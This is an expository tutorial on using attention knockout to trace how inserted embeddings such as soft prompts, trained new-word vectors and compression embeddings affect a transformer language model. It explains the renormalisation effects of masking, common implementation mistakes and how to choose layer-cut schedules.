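# Using attention knockout to trace where an inserted embedding affects a language model

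## What an inserted embedding is and how it reaches the rest of the text

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a language model looks up one vector for each token, its embedding, in a fixed table. The layers after that table apply the same arithmetic to any vector of the right length. A researcher can therefore fill an input position with an inserted embedding, a vector that is not the embedding of any token in the vocabulary, and the model will process it like any other embedding. People use inserted embeddings to make a model do a particular task, teach it a new word, compress a long passage into one position, or give it part of an image.

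These vectors are hard to interpret because no word corresponds to them, and often all we know about one is how it affects the output. Attention knockout is a way to find where in the model that effect arises. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed the method for ordinary text in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The experimenter blocks one position from receiving information from another at chosen layers, then measures how the output changes. Applied to an inserted embedding, the method can show at which layers information from the vector reaches the rest of the text. It works because of how a transformer layer moves information between positions.

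### One decoder layer

The models in question are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Every position $i$ starts with its embedding $x_i^0$, and a stack of $L$ layers updates that vector in turn. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, who leave out bias terms and normalisation, layer $\ell$ computes

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

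where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of an attention sublayer and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Both sublayers add to the vector and neither replaces it, so each position carries a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote, and what a layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at position $i$ into probabilities for the next token.

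The MLP is local, meaning that it computes the update for position $i$ only from the stream at position $i$. In most models that stream already includes $a_i^{\ell}$, but some, such as GPT-J, run the MLP in parallel with attention, so its input is just $x_i^{\ell-1}$. Layer normalisation, which the equation omits, also rescales each position's vector separately.

Attention is the sublayer that mixes positions. It consists of several heads that run independently and add their results together. Each head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every position. The score between a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$ is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of the head's dimension:

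$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

A causal mask then sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that no position receives anything from its future. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive weights that sum to one,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

and the head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which an output matrix maps back into the stream. The weight $A_{ij}$ amounts to a link from $i$ to $j$ at one layer in one head: an attention edge. To say that position $i$ "reads from" position $j$ means only that this link carries some weight.

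When a vector $e$ is inserted at position 0, the text occupies positions 1 to $n$. Only the term $a_i^{\ell}$ in the update equation contains information from other positions. (Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a model that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one.) At the first layer, the text can therefore receive information about $e$ only over edges that read from position 0. At later layers, a text position can read from position 0 again or from another text position that already has information about $e$. If every edge from the text to position 0 had zero weight in every head at every layer, the text's streams would be the same as if the vector were absent, except for a shift in position numbering, which has no effect in models that encode only the distance between positions. Every influence of $e$ on the text therefore passes through at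 least one edge that reads from position 0.

The model's prediction at position 0 is an exception, since it comes straight from that position's stream and needs no such edge.

The causal mask also means that position 0 can attend only to itself, so its residual stream at every layer depends only on $e$. Its keys and values are therefore the same whatever text follows. If the vector is inserted in the middle of a sentence, its position also attends to the earlier words, so later positions that attend to it receive a mixture of information from the vector and those words.

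### What one more key does to a head

Because the softmax weights must sum to one, an extra key changes a head's output in two ways. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, work this out exactly for learned vectors that stand before a text. For a single inserted vector their result reduces to

$$h_i' = (1-\lambda_i)\,h_i + \lambda_i v_0, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\exp(s_{i0})}{\exp(s_{i0}) + \sum_{1 \le j \le i} \exp(s_{ij})}$$

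where $h_i$ is what the head would output from the text alone, $v_0$ is the inserted position's value vector, and $\lambda_i$ is the attention weight on that position. He and colleagues started from vectors that enter at every layer. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) gives the same split for vectors inserted at the input.

The second term is the value that the inserted position contributes. The first term reflects a less obvious effect, which is that the inserted position takes weight from the text. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two text tokens, and the key of an inserted vector then draws half of the total. The text weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and the inserted vector gets 0.5. Even if $v_0$ were zero, the head would write only half as much of the text into the stream, so a vector can disturb the model without adding any content. Cutting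 the edge removes the inserted value and also restores the text weights to 0.6 and 0.4, because the softmax renormalizes them.

The size of $\lambda_i$ depends on the number of text keys and how their scores compare with the inserted key's. If the inserted key scored the same as each of 200 text keys, it would receive 1/201 of the attention weight. To receive half, it would need to score higher than each of them by $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor results of learned prefixes on modern models to this trade-off, in which a long input leaves little attention for the prefix and a long prefix leaves little for the input.

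In the example, the two text weights also kept their ratio of 3 to 2, because the ratio depends only on their own scores. Petrov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a prefix can therefore only bias a head's output and cannot change how attention is divided among the text tokens. Wang and colleagues accept this argument for shallow models, but they measured attention patterns in large, deep models and found that a prefix changed them considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The update equation explains the difference, because layer 2 computes its queries and keys from the stream that the heads in layer 1 have written to. From the second layer on, the text's own vectors may already have changed, so the $h_i$ in the formula may differ from those in an undisturbed run.

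In a direct read, information passes from the inserted position to another position over one edge. If that information then travels on through other positions, this is called a relay.

### Soft prompts, new words, compressed text and image patches

The oldest use of inserted embeddings in language models is to adapt a model by training few parameters. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few learned vectors, called a soft prompt, before the embedded input and train only those vectors, leaving the model's weights frozen. For models with more than a billion parameters, this adds less than 0.01% task-specific parameters. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) instead add separate learned vectors to the keys and values of every layer. When they restricted training to the embedding layer, performance dropped significantly. This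 fits the mechanics above, because a vector at the front of the input determines its keys and values at every layer only through the model's frozen weights, whereas a prefix can set each of them freely. Such a prefix is not strictly an inserted embedding, but its effect on a single head follows the same formula.

A learned vector can also serve as a word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, add a new word to the vocabulary of a frozen model and train only its embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses to prompts that contain the word. In one test, they took instructions that asked the model to ensure a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, and replaced "ensure" with the new word. On held-out instructions, a base Gemma model never met the length constraint with the ordinary wording, but it did so much more often with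 the new word. A user can put such a word anywhere in a sentence, whereas a soft prompt comes before every input. Although the new word has a row in the embedding table, its vector still counts as an inserted embedding because the frozen layers were trained without it.

In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) train a single embedding to replace the several pieces into which a tokenizer splits a word, such as the three it might use for "palatable". They run the model on a short snippet with the original pieces, run it again with the single new token, and adjust the new embedding until the hidden states at later positions agree. The loss covers only positions that can attend to the new token, so the method trains the vector directly for its effect on the rest of the text. On biomedical benchmarks, averaged over eight models, the new embeddings scored 64.6, compared with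 66.5 for the original tokenization and 60.8 for the mean of the pieces' embeddings. One vector can evidently replace several fairly well, at least when the pieces form a word that the model has already learned.

A compression embedding has to carry far more. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, optimise a fresh vector for each passage $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by minimising

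$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid e, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

with the model frozen, so that the model reproduces the passage when it starts from $e$. They lengthen the target one token at a time and stop when perfect reconstruction fails within a fixed budget. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, one vector held 1,438 tokens on average. The same vector degrades the model's performance on other tasks, and the study used attention knockout to trace that damage.

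Models that take images as well as text routinely use inserted embeddings. In LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023, an image encoder produces one feature vector for each small patch of the picture, and a learned projection maps each vector to the width of the language model's embeddings. LLaVA computes hundreds of these vectors anew for each image and places them in the input alongside the word embeddings.

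None of this applies to the steering vectors that researchers add to the residual stream partway through the model. A vector added after layer 15 affects only later layers, because layers 1 to 15 have already run at every position. An inserted embedding is present from the first layer, so it can affect any layer. Researchers also usually add a steering vector directly to the residual streams of the text positions. It doesn't reach them through attention, so there is no separate source position for a knockout to block.

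### Which reads matter, and how early is "early"

If an inserted vector at position 0 is followed by 100 text tokens in a 32-layer model, each text position can read it directly at every layer, which gives 3,200 attention edges for each head index. Information that a text position reads at one layer can pass to another position only at a later layer, so earlier reads can spread further. A read at the first layer leaves 31 layers for relaying and processing the information, while a read at the last layer can alter only the prediction at the position that made it. Tracing the vector's effect therefore requires finding out at which layers the rest of the text reads it and which of those reads change the output.

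"Early layers" is a loose term in this literature. Tarasov and colleagues write of the first few or first several layers without giving a number. A fair reading is the first quarter at most, which means up to 6 of the 24 layers in SmolLM2-1.7B and up to 8 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, both of which they use in their knockout experiments. Layer numbering also differs, because Tarasov and colleagues count from 0 and Geva and colleagues count from 1.

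Independent evidence suggests that much can happen in so few layers. Dobler and colleagues varied the layer at which they matched hidden states in Llama3-8B-Instruct, also a 32-layer model, and found that matching after layer four gave good benchmark results. They take this as a sign that much of the information about how a word's pieces combine enters the stream early. This inference is uncertain because their loss doesn't constrain the new token's own stream, and later layers can still read from it. The good results could mean that those later reads matter little, or that a vector trained on the early reads also happens to work for the later ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require blocking the later reads while leaving the early ones in place.

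## How to cut an attention edge

The causal mask already blocks every attention edge to a later position by adding minus infinity to its score, which leaves the edge no weight after the softmax. To block another edge, the experimenter adds another minus infinity to the mask. Geva and colleagues write the cut as

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } j \in [1, H]$$

where $M^{\ell+1,j}$ is the mask that head $j$ of layer $\ell+1$ adds to its scores, $r$ is the reading position, $c$ is the position it reads from, and $H$ is the number of heads. The superscript is $\ell+1$ because attention in that layer works on the vectors that layer $\ell$ produced. The cut therefore stops position $r$ from reading the layer-$\ell$ vector at position $c$.

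Anyone implementing this from the paper by Geva and colleagues will find the condition $r \le c$, but a causal model has an edge from $r$ to $c$ only if $c \le r$. Geva and colleagues also call the reading position the "source" and the position it reads from the "target", which is the reverse of the usage here.

Since each head has its own mask, the same operation can cut the edge in a single head. For tracing, it makes sense to start by cutting it in every head, because any head left uncut can still carry information directly between the two positions at that layer.

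### The experiment that introduced the method

Geva and colleagues studied how a model completes a factual statement such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion. They sampled queries from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, using 1,209 that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly.

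The model makes its prediction at the last position, so information about the subject (here "Beats Music") has to reach that position through attention. In separate runs, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from reading the subject tokens, the other tokens, or itself, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. They repeated this around every layer, each time blocking a window of adjacent layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. The results therefore show only approximately which layers the last position uses to read the information.

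Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%, for example from 0.5 to 0.2. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. The order of the two drops was the same whether the subject came before or after the words that express the relation. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last position first takes in information about the relation and then extracts the answer from the subject's position.

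Attention knockout finds where information moves, whereas causal tracing, an earlier method from Meng and colleagues, finds where information is located by perturbing the input tokens and testing which internal vectors restore the original prediction. A knockout blocks only direct attention to the subject within a window of layers. The last position can still attend to the subject at layers outside the window, or to later words that may have picked up information about the subject at earlier layers. The probability that remains after the cut is therefore not evidence that the model could answer without the subject.

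In this experiment there was one reading position and several positions to read from. An inserted embedding calls for the opposite arrangement, with one position to read from and many readers. For a vector at position $p$ and a chosen set of layers $C$, the cut is

$$M_{rp}^{\ell,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } r > p,\; j \in [1,H],\; \ell \in C$$

where $\ell$ now stands for the layer whose attention changes. In the attention matrix, where each row belongs to a reader, this removes a column below the diagonal. Tarasov and colleagues make this kind of cut with the compression embedding at position 0.

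### What happens to one head

A cut reverses the effect of adding a key. If a head at some reading position gives weight $a$ to the inserted position $p$ and weights $A_j$ to the others, the formula of He and colleagues splits its output into

$$o = a\,v_p + (1-a)\,o', \qquad o' = \sum_{j \ne p} \frac{A_j}{1-a}\, v_j$$

where $o'$ is the average of the other values, with weights rescaled to sum to one. After the cut, the softmax divides each remaining exponential by a smaller total, because $\exp(s_p)$ has dropped out of it. The remaining exponentials made up a share $1-a$ of the old total, so each weight $A_j$ becomes $A_j/(1-a)$. The new output is exactly $o'$.

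Suppose a head has weights of 0.6 on the inserted position and 0.3 and 0.1 on two text tokens. After the cut, the weights are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The text tokens keep their ratio of 3 to 1, but each contributes 2.5 times as much as before.

The change in the head's output is

$$o' - o = -a\,v_p + a\,o'$$

The first term is the lost contribution from the inserted position. The second is the extra contribution from the text positions, whose weights are renormalised to sum to one. If $v_p$ equals $o'$, the two terms cancel and the cut has no effect on this head's output, however much weight the inserted position had.

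The effect of renormalisation grows quickly as $a$ approaches one. If a head gives 95% of its weight to the inserted position, the cut multiplies the contributions from text positions by 20. Such heads occur because many models use the first position as an attention sink, which receives a lot of weight whatever its content. Tarasov and colleagues found that 20–60% of attention went to the compression embedding in certain intermediate layers. For a head at those averages, the text contributions would grow by a factor of 1.25 to 2.5, and they would grow more for heads above the average.

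Whether this growth is a distortion depends on what the experimenter is comparing. At the first layer, the text positions still hold their ordinary embeddings. If the model encodes only the distance between positions, a cut there gives every head exactly the output it would have had without the inserted vector, so renormalisation only returns the weight that the vector took. At layer 20, if the earlier layers were left uncut, the text's streams may already differ from those of an undisturbed run. The cut still produces $o'$, but this $o'$ comes from altered queries, keys and values, and may be an output that the head would never produce in ordinary use.

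Tarasov and colleagues say their cut completely removes the embedding's influence on the residual stream at the chosen layers while "leaving all other computation intact". Both claims need qualifying. The cut only stops text tokens from attending directly to the embedding at those layers, and information they took in at earlier layers can still affect later computation.

A cut at a single layer leaves every other attention score at that layer unchanged, along with the queries, keys and values. Everything after the softmax can change, including the other attention weights and the head's output. The MLP then receives a different input in the same layer, or one layer later in a parallel model such as GPT-J. If the cut covers several layers, the scores can also change from the second of those layers on. The phrase is accurate only as a description of what the experimenters edited.

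### Other ways to cut, and what each one holds fixed

An experimenter can intervene at other points in the same head. The table applies several interventions to the example above, with made-up values of 5 for the inserted position and 2 and 4 for the two text tokens. (Real values are vectors, but one number each is enough to show the differences.)

| Intervention | Weights (inserted, text, text) | Head output | What it holds fixed |
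|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.0 | Everything |
| Set the score to minus infinity | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.5 | The other scores and the ratio of the text weights |
| Zero the weight after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 | The text weights |
| Zero the value vector | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 | All weights |
| Replace the value with an average of 3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.8 | All weights and a typical contribution |
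| Delete the cache entry | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.5 | The same as the score cut, but only for later tokens |
| Make attention uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.67 | The values |

Zeroing the weight after the softmax removes $a\,v_p$ but leaves the text contributions at their old size, so the head's output is usually smaller than anything the later layers normally receive from it. The difference between this output and the score cut's is $a\,o'$, the renormalisation term.

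Comparing a score cut with zeroing the weight after the softmax helps separate the harm done by the vector's content from the harm done by the weight it takes from the text. A score cut removes both at the chosen layer, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Zeroing the weight after the softmax removes the content but leaves the text contributions as small as before. If both interventions restore the model's performance equally well, the content probably caused the harm. If only the score cut helps, the lost weight is the more likely cause.

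Zeroing the value vector gives the same head output as zeroing the attention weight, but it is harder to limit to particular attending positions. A mask has a separate entry for each pair of positions, whereas every position that attends to the inserted embedding uses the same value vector, including the inserted position itself. If the embedding is at position 0, it can attend only to itself, so zeroing its value removes its entire attention output and changes its own residual stream in later layers. Heads may also share values. In Llama-3.1-8B, each set of keys and values serves four query heads, so zeroing a value for only one of them requires special code.

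Substituting an average value vector avoids the unusually small output. To compute the average, the experimenter could run the model on compression embeddings for many other passages and average their value vectors at each layer and head. The substitution keeps what compression embeddings have in common and removes what is specific to this one. It is useful for studying which passage the embedding encodes, but less useful for studying harm, because the harm may come from features that all compression embeddings share.

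During generation, a model stores the keys and values of past positions in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again, which makes deleting cache entries a convenient way to cut an edge. Deleting the inserted position's entry at a given layer has the same effect on later tokens as masking it at that layer. It doesn't change the prompt tokens that attended to the inserted vector before the deletion, and later tokens can still attend to those. Filling the entry with zeros doesn't work, because a key of zeros has a score of zero with every query, and $\exp(0)$ is 1. Alongside two text tokens with scores of −1 and −2, the zeroed key would receive about two thirds of the attention weight.

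Deleting a cache entry can also shift positions. Some code computes the next token's position from the cache length, so removing an entry moves every later token back one place. The output then changes for a reason unrelated to the inserted vector.

Uniform attention serves a different purpose. Garg and Beck (2026) used it in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* to study how models answer correctly when part of the input is corrupted. In one experiment, they trained a 10-layer transformer without MLPs to continue number sequences, then replaced some of the numbers with zeros. To test whether recovery depended on particular heads, they set the softmax weights of 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer to $1/(i+1)$ for every position that reader $i$ can see, counting positions from 0.

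The change made little difference. With all eight heads uniform, accuracy was 95.3% when 10% of the numbers were corrupted and 65.0% when 30% were, compared with 94.9% and 67.0% for the unaltered model. These are averages over the ten layers, so they could hide one layer that mattered more than the others. But no layer was indispensable at 10% corruption, because a score of zero for one layer would have limited the average to 90%. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any particular set of heads within one layer.

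Uniform attention, however, doesn't cut attention to an inserted embedding. The first text token still puts half of its weight on the vector at position 0, and the hundredth puts 1/101 there. The intervention prevents a head from weighting some positions more than others, and for some text tokens it may even increase the weight on the inserted position.

Geva and colleagues used a coarser intervention later in the same paper. They set the whole attention output $a_i^\ell$ at the last subject position to zero for ten consecutive layers, and did the same with the MLP output in separate runs. They found that the early MLPs contributed most to building up information about the subject. Zeroing a text token's attention output would stop the token from reading an inserted vector, but it would also stop it from reading the rest of the text, so the result couldn't be attributed to the vector.

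The score cut is the best choice for a first trace because it is the only option here that removes the direct read for any chosen set of readers and leaves the head with a proper weighted average. Zeroing the weights after the softmax is a good second run, because comparing the two results shows how much of the effect comes from renormalisation.

### Mistakes in the implementation

Most mistakes in a knockout produce plausible numbers and no error message, so it helps to run a test with a known answer. If the cut covers every head at every layer, no information from the inserted vector can reach the text. Replacing the vector with a random one should therefore leave the logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token, identical at every text position. Only the logits at the inserted position should change, and any other difference means that an edge is still open.

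A common mistake is to mask the whole column, including the inserted position's edge to itself. At position 0, that is the only edge the causal mask allows, so every entry in the row becomes minus infinity and the softmax divides zero by zero. In many implementations the result is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to the text in the next layer and makes the error obvious. Masking the inserted position in that layer doesn't stop the spread, because zero times NaN is still NaN.

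Many programs use a very large negative number in place of minus infinity, and then the failure raises no error. All the scores in position 0's row round to the same value, so the softmax spreads the weight evenly over the sequence, including later positions. Position 0 then holds an average of the future text, which any layer outside the cut can pass on to earlier words. The random-vector test won't catch this, because it cuts every layer, which leaves no text position attending to position 0. Comparing the stream at position 0 with and without the cut will catch it, because that stream depends only on the inserted vector and should be the same at every layer.

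Tarasov and colleagues don't specify in their protocol description how they treated this edge. The safe choice is to leave it open, as the condition $r > p$ does in the formula above. The vector then goes through the same processing as it would without the cut, and the layers outside the cut read the same keys and values from it.

Layer numbering is another source of error. Geva and colleagues count layers from 1 and apply the mask in layer $\ell+1$, so $\ell = 0$ refers to the input embeddings and the cut falls in the first layer. Most code counts layers from 0 and calls that layer "layer 0", so the $\ell$ in the formula is already the code's index, and adding 1 to it cuts one layer too late. Saved hidden states are numbered differently, because the list usually begins with the embeddings. The entry at index 5 is then the output of the fifth layer, which the code calls layer 4.

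In a plot of single-layer cuts, this mistake shifts the whole curve sideways by one layer, which is hard to notice by eye. The mistake is more serious in a cut that should run from the first layer upwards, because it leaves the first layer uncut, and information read there has the most later layers to spread through. Comparing the text's residual streams with and without a single-layer cut reveals the error. They should be identical up to the input of the chosen layer and differ from its attention output onwards.

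Batching can also put the cut in the wrong column. Programs often add padding tokens at the start of shorter texts so that they can process a batch together. This moves the inserted vector out of column 0 in those texts, so a mask on column 0 blocks only padding. A sign of this error is that results for the same text change depending on which other texts are in the batch.

When the model generates text token by token, the mask has to cover the new tokens as well as the prompt. The model first processes the prompt in one pass, and a custom mask usually covers only that pass. Each new token adds a row to the attention matrix, and unless the code extends the mask to that row, the token attends to the inserted vector at every layer. The first generated token is still correct, because the model predicts it from the last position of the prompt, where the cut applied. From the second token on, the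 output becomes more like that of the uncut run. You can detect this by recording the attention weight on the inserted position, which is zero throughout the prompt and rises above zero as soon as generation starts. The knockout experiments of Tarasov and colleagues don't have this problem, because they score fixed text and don't generate any.

### When the arithmetic changes along with the mask

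Even with a correct mask, the two runs may differ in an unintended way if they use different kernels, the programs that compute attention. FlashAttention-2, a widely used fast kernel, supports the ordinary causal mask but in its standard form doesn't support arbitrary masks, so a knockout often requires a slower kernel. The two kernels compute the same formula but add the terms in a different order, which can change the last digits of the result because of rounding. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

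Differences this small usually don't matter, but an appendix to *Progressive Cramming* reports a case in which they did. Tarasov and colleagues optimised each compression embedding until the model predicted every token of the passage correctly under teacher forcing, where the model receives the true preceding tokens at every step. They then let the model generate the passage greedily, feeding its own most probable token back in at each step. Since every prediction was correct given the true prefix, greedy generation should have reproduced the whole passage. It reproduced only 68.5% on average with Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5% with the smaller Pythia-1.4B.

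Tarasov and colleagues attribute the gap between teacher forcing and greedy generation to a difference in sequence length. Under teacher forcing, the model processes the whole passage at once, while in greedy generation the sequence grows one token at a time. FlashAttention processes the keys in blocks and adds up its terms in an order that depends on the total length, so the results can differ in the last digits. The optimisation stops as soon as the correct token's logit is the highest, even by a tiny margin, so a difference that small can put another token first. These errors tend to come early in the passage, and everything after them goes wrong too.

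They tested this explanation by running greedy generation with passes of constant length, which recovered most of the lost tokens. Switching to 32-bit precision did not, and they take this as evidence that the cause is the order of addition, not the size of the rounding errors. But the order matters only because of rounding, so the distinction is not that clear. Switching to 32-bit may have failed because its arithmetic also differs from the pass in which the embedding met its target, and with no margin any difference can change a token.

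The finding also qualifies the paper's main tables, which list 100% greedy accuracy for progressive cramming. Tarasov and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that perfect greedy reconstruction depends on the decoding procedure as much as on the embedding. They prefer to decode with the same kernel and pass length as in training. Alternatively, they can require the correct token to win by a minimum margin, but this reduces how much text fits in the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, a margin of 2 raised greedy accuracy to 97.1%, and the vector held 1,251 tokens. A margin of 1 reached 100% when they also gave extra weight to the tokens that fell short of it, but the vector then held only 700 tokens, about half as many as without a margin.

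In this case, changing the order of addition lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points without any cut. If an experimenter ran the uncut model with FlashAttention and the cut model with another kernel, a similar loss could look like an effect of the knockout. Greedy generation is the most sensitive, because one wrong token spoils the rest. A multiple-choice score is much less sensitive, since a tiny numerical difference can change an answer only when two options are nearly tied. Running the uncut baseline through the same kernel as the cut model, at the same sequence length and with a custom mask that blocks only the usual future positions, avoids the problem in both cases.

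## Which layers to cut and what the result implies

An experimenter can independently cut or keep the direct reads of an inserted vector at each layer, so a 32-layer model has $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible sets of layers to cut. Experimenters can test only a tiny fraction of these, so their choice of sets determines which explanations they can tell apart. Researchers mostly use four schedules, all of which cut blocks of consecutive layers.

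### The four schedules

Suppose the inserted vector lowers the model's accuracy on a test. The baseline is the accuracy without the vector, and full recovery means a cut brings accuracy back to the baseline.

| Schedule | Layers cut in one run | Runs for 32 layers | What full recovery implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | $\ell$ only | 32 | The harm needs the read at layer $\ell$ |
| Window of width $w$ | $\ell$ to $\ell+w-1$ | $33-w$ | The harm needs at least one read inside the window |
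| Forward cumulative | 0 to $k$ | 32 | Reads after layer $k$ can't do the harm by themselves |
| Reverse cumulative | $k$ to 31 | 32 | Reads before layer $k$ can't do the harm by themselves |

After a forward cut through layer $k$, the text positions enter layer $k+1$ with the same residual streams they would have had without the vector, at least in a model that encodes only the distance between positions. The run therefore shows the vector's effect when the text positions can first attend to it at layer $k+1$. In a reverse cut from layer $k$, the text positions attend to the vector as usual through layer $k-1$ but not afterward, and any information they have already received from it stays in their residual streams.

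The single-layer, forward and reverse schedules together need 93 different runs over the whole test set rather than 96, because cutting only layer 0, cutting only layer 31 and cutting every layer each belong to two schedules. With 500 questions and four possible answers to score for each, that is 186,000 forward passes. Storing the streams from one run and starting the next run at the first layer that differs saves nearly half the computation.

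### Why one layer is often too little, and how wide a window should be

A single-layer cut leaves the other 31 layers open, so it can miss a read that matters. Geva and colleagues repeated their experiment on factual statements with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. In GPT-2 XL, stopping the last position from reading the words that express the relation clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer with nine-layer windows, but hardly changed it when they cut one layer at a time. They suggest that the model processes this information over several layers.

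Geva and colleagues also cut several layers at once to reduce the chance that information has passed between the two positions at an earlier layer. Only a forward cumulative cut rules this out.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compared blocking attention in windows of adjacent layers with blocking it in single layers. It tested Laya, a 28-layer encoder for multiple-choice questions. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token in front of them. When the researchers moved the correct name onto a wrong description, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with that name in 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 lowered this to 16.2%. Blocking it only in layer 16, the most effective single layer, lowered it by 41.2 points, to about 26%.

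Several layers each seem to contribute a share of the window's 50.7-point effect, with layer 16 contributing most of it. Cutting layer 16 alone produces four fifths of the effect, and cutting layer 17 alone produces at least five points. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model reads the name redundantly across several layers, because no single layer matched the window. The word "redundantly" doesn't quite fit their results, since single-layer cuts would have had much less effect if one read could replace another.

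Cutting a window of layers blurs the location of an effect. If only the read at layer 10 matters, every five-layer window from 6–10 to 10–14 gives full recovery, so one layer shows up as a plateau five windows wide. The edges of the plateau identify the layer when the results are clean, but noise and partial effects turn the edges into slopes. Effects in the first layers are easier to miss because fewer windows include those layers. Only one full five-layer window contains layer 0, so an effect there appears as a single point and is easy to dismiss as noise.

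*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) describes the same trade-off for Mamba, an architecture that passes information forward in a running state instead of through attention. Small windows produced short surges at particular layers and large windows produced smoother curves, but the critical region stayed in the same place. The paper recommends smaller windows for smaller models, since a window of nine can block 37.5% of a small model's layers. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) used a default width of three in a vision-language model and found that other widths changed the values slightly but not the conclusions.

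Researchers seem to choose windows that cover roughly a sixth of the model's layers. Geva and colleagues used 9 of 48 layers in one model and 5 of 28 in another, and Khan and colleagues used 4 of 28. In a 32-layer model, a similar window would be five or six layers, which is too wide to show which of the first eight layers matter. Narrower windows or cumulative cuts are better for that.

Geva and colleagues also found that wider windows had larger effects. They expected this, because cutting more edges also makes it harder for the model to process the input. A larger effect from a wider window therefore isn't by itself evidence that the added layers carry information about the vector. In GPT-J, any two full windows of 21 layers share at least 14 of the model's 28 layers, so comparing them also reveals little about where the vector has its effect.

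### A four-layer example

A model with four layers is small enough to work out every schedule by hand. Suppose its baseline accuracy is 60 and the inserted vector lowers it to 40. There are many possible causes, including these:

- **Case A:** only the read at layer 0 does harm.
- **Case B:** the reads at layers 0 and 2 are each enough to do the full harm.
- **Case C:** the harm needs both the read at layer 0 and the read at layer 2.

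Case B could arise if the inserted position contains much the same harmful content at both layers. Case C could arise if attending to the vector at layer 0 changes the text tokens' queries, and the text tokens attend to the vector at layer 2 only because of that change.

The accuracies follow from checking which reads each cut leaves open.

| Case | Single: 0, 1, 2, 3 | Windows of two: 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 | Forward: 0, 0–1, 0–2, 0–3 | Reverse: 3, 2–3, 1–3, 0–3 |
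|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only layer 0 | 60, 40, 40, 40 | 60, 40, 40 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 40, 40, 40, 60 |
| B: either layer is enough | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 60, 60 | 40, 40, 40, 60 |
| C: both layers needed | 60, 40, 60, 40 | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 40, 60, 60, 60 |

Forward cutting can't distinguish a single harmful read at layer 0 from harm that requires both a read at layer 0 and a later one, because cutting layer 0 removes the harm either way. Early recovery in a forward curve therefore shows only that late reads are harmless without the early ones. Reverse cutting separates these two cases, but it can't distinguish a single harmful read at layer 0 from a read at layer 0 and a later one that are each enough to cause the harm.

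The single-layer schedule gives a different pattern for each case. However, when either read is enough, it gives 40 at every layer, so it doesn't show where the reads are. A window can locate them only if it covers both layers, which here requires a width of three. If the two reads were at layers 2 and 20 of a larger model, the window would need a width of 19, and cumulative cuts would be more practical.

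The forward and reverse curves are most useful together. Let $f$ be the layer at which the forward curve recovers, and $r$ the layer at which the reverse curve recovers:

- If $r < f$, there are two separate groups of reads that can each do the harm. Reads at layers 0 to $r$ are enough, and so are reads from layer $f$ upwards. When either read is enough, as in case B, $r = 0$ and $f = 2$.
- If $f < r$, the harm needs at least one read from layers 0 to $f$ and at least one from layer $r$ upwards. When both reads are needed, as in case C, $f = 0$ and $r = 2$.
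- If $f = r$, the simplest explanation is one harmful read at that layer.

The last inference is not certain. Suppose the read at layer 1 is enough to cause the harm by itself, and the reads at layers 0 and 2 are enough together. Both curves then recover at layer 1, even though cutting only layer 1 leaves the harm in place. Testing that single-layer cut would reveal the mistake.

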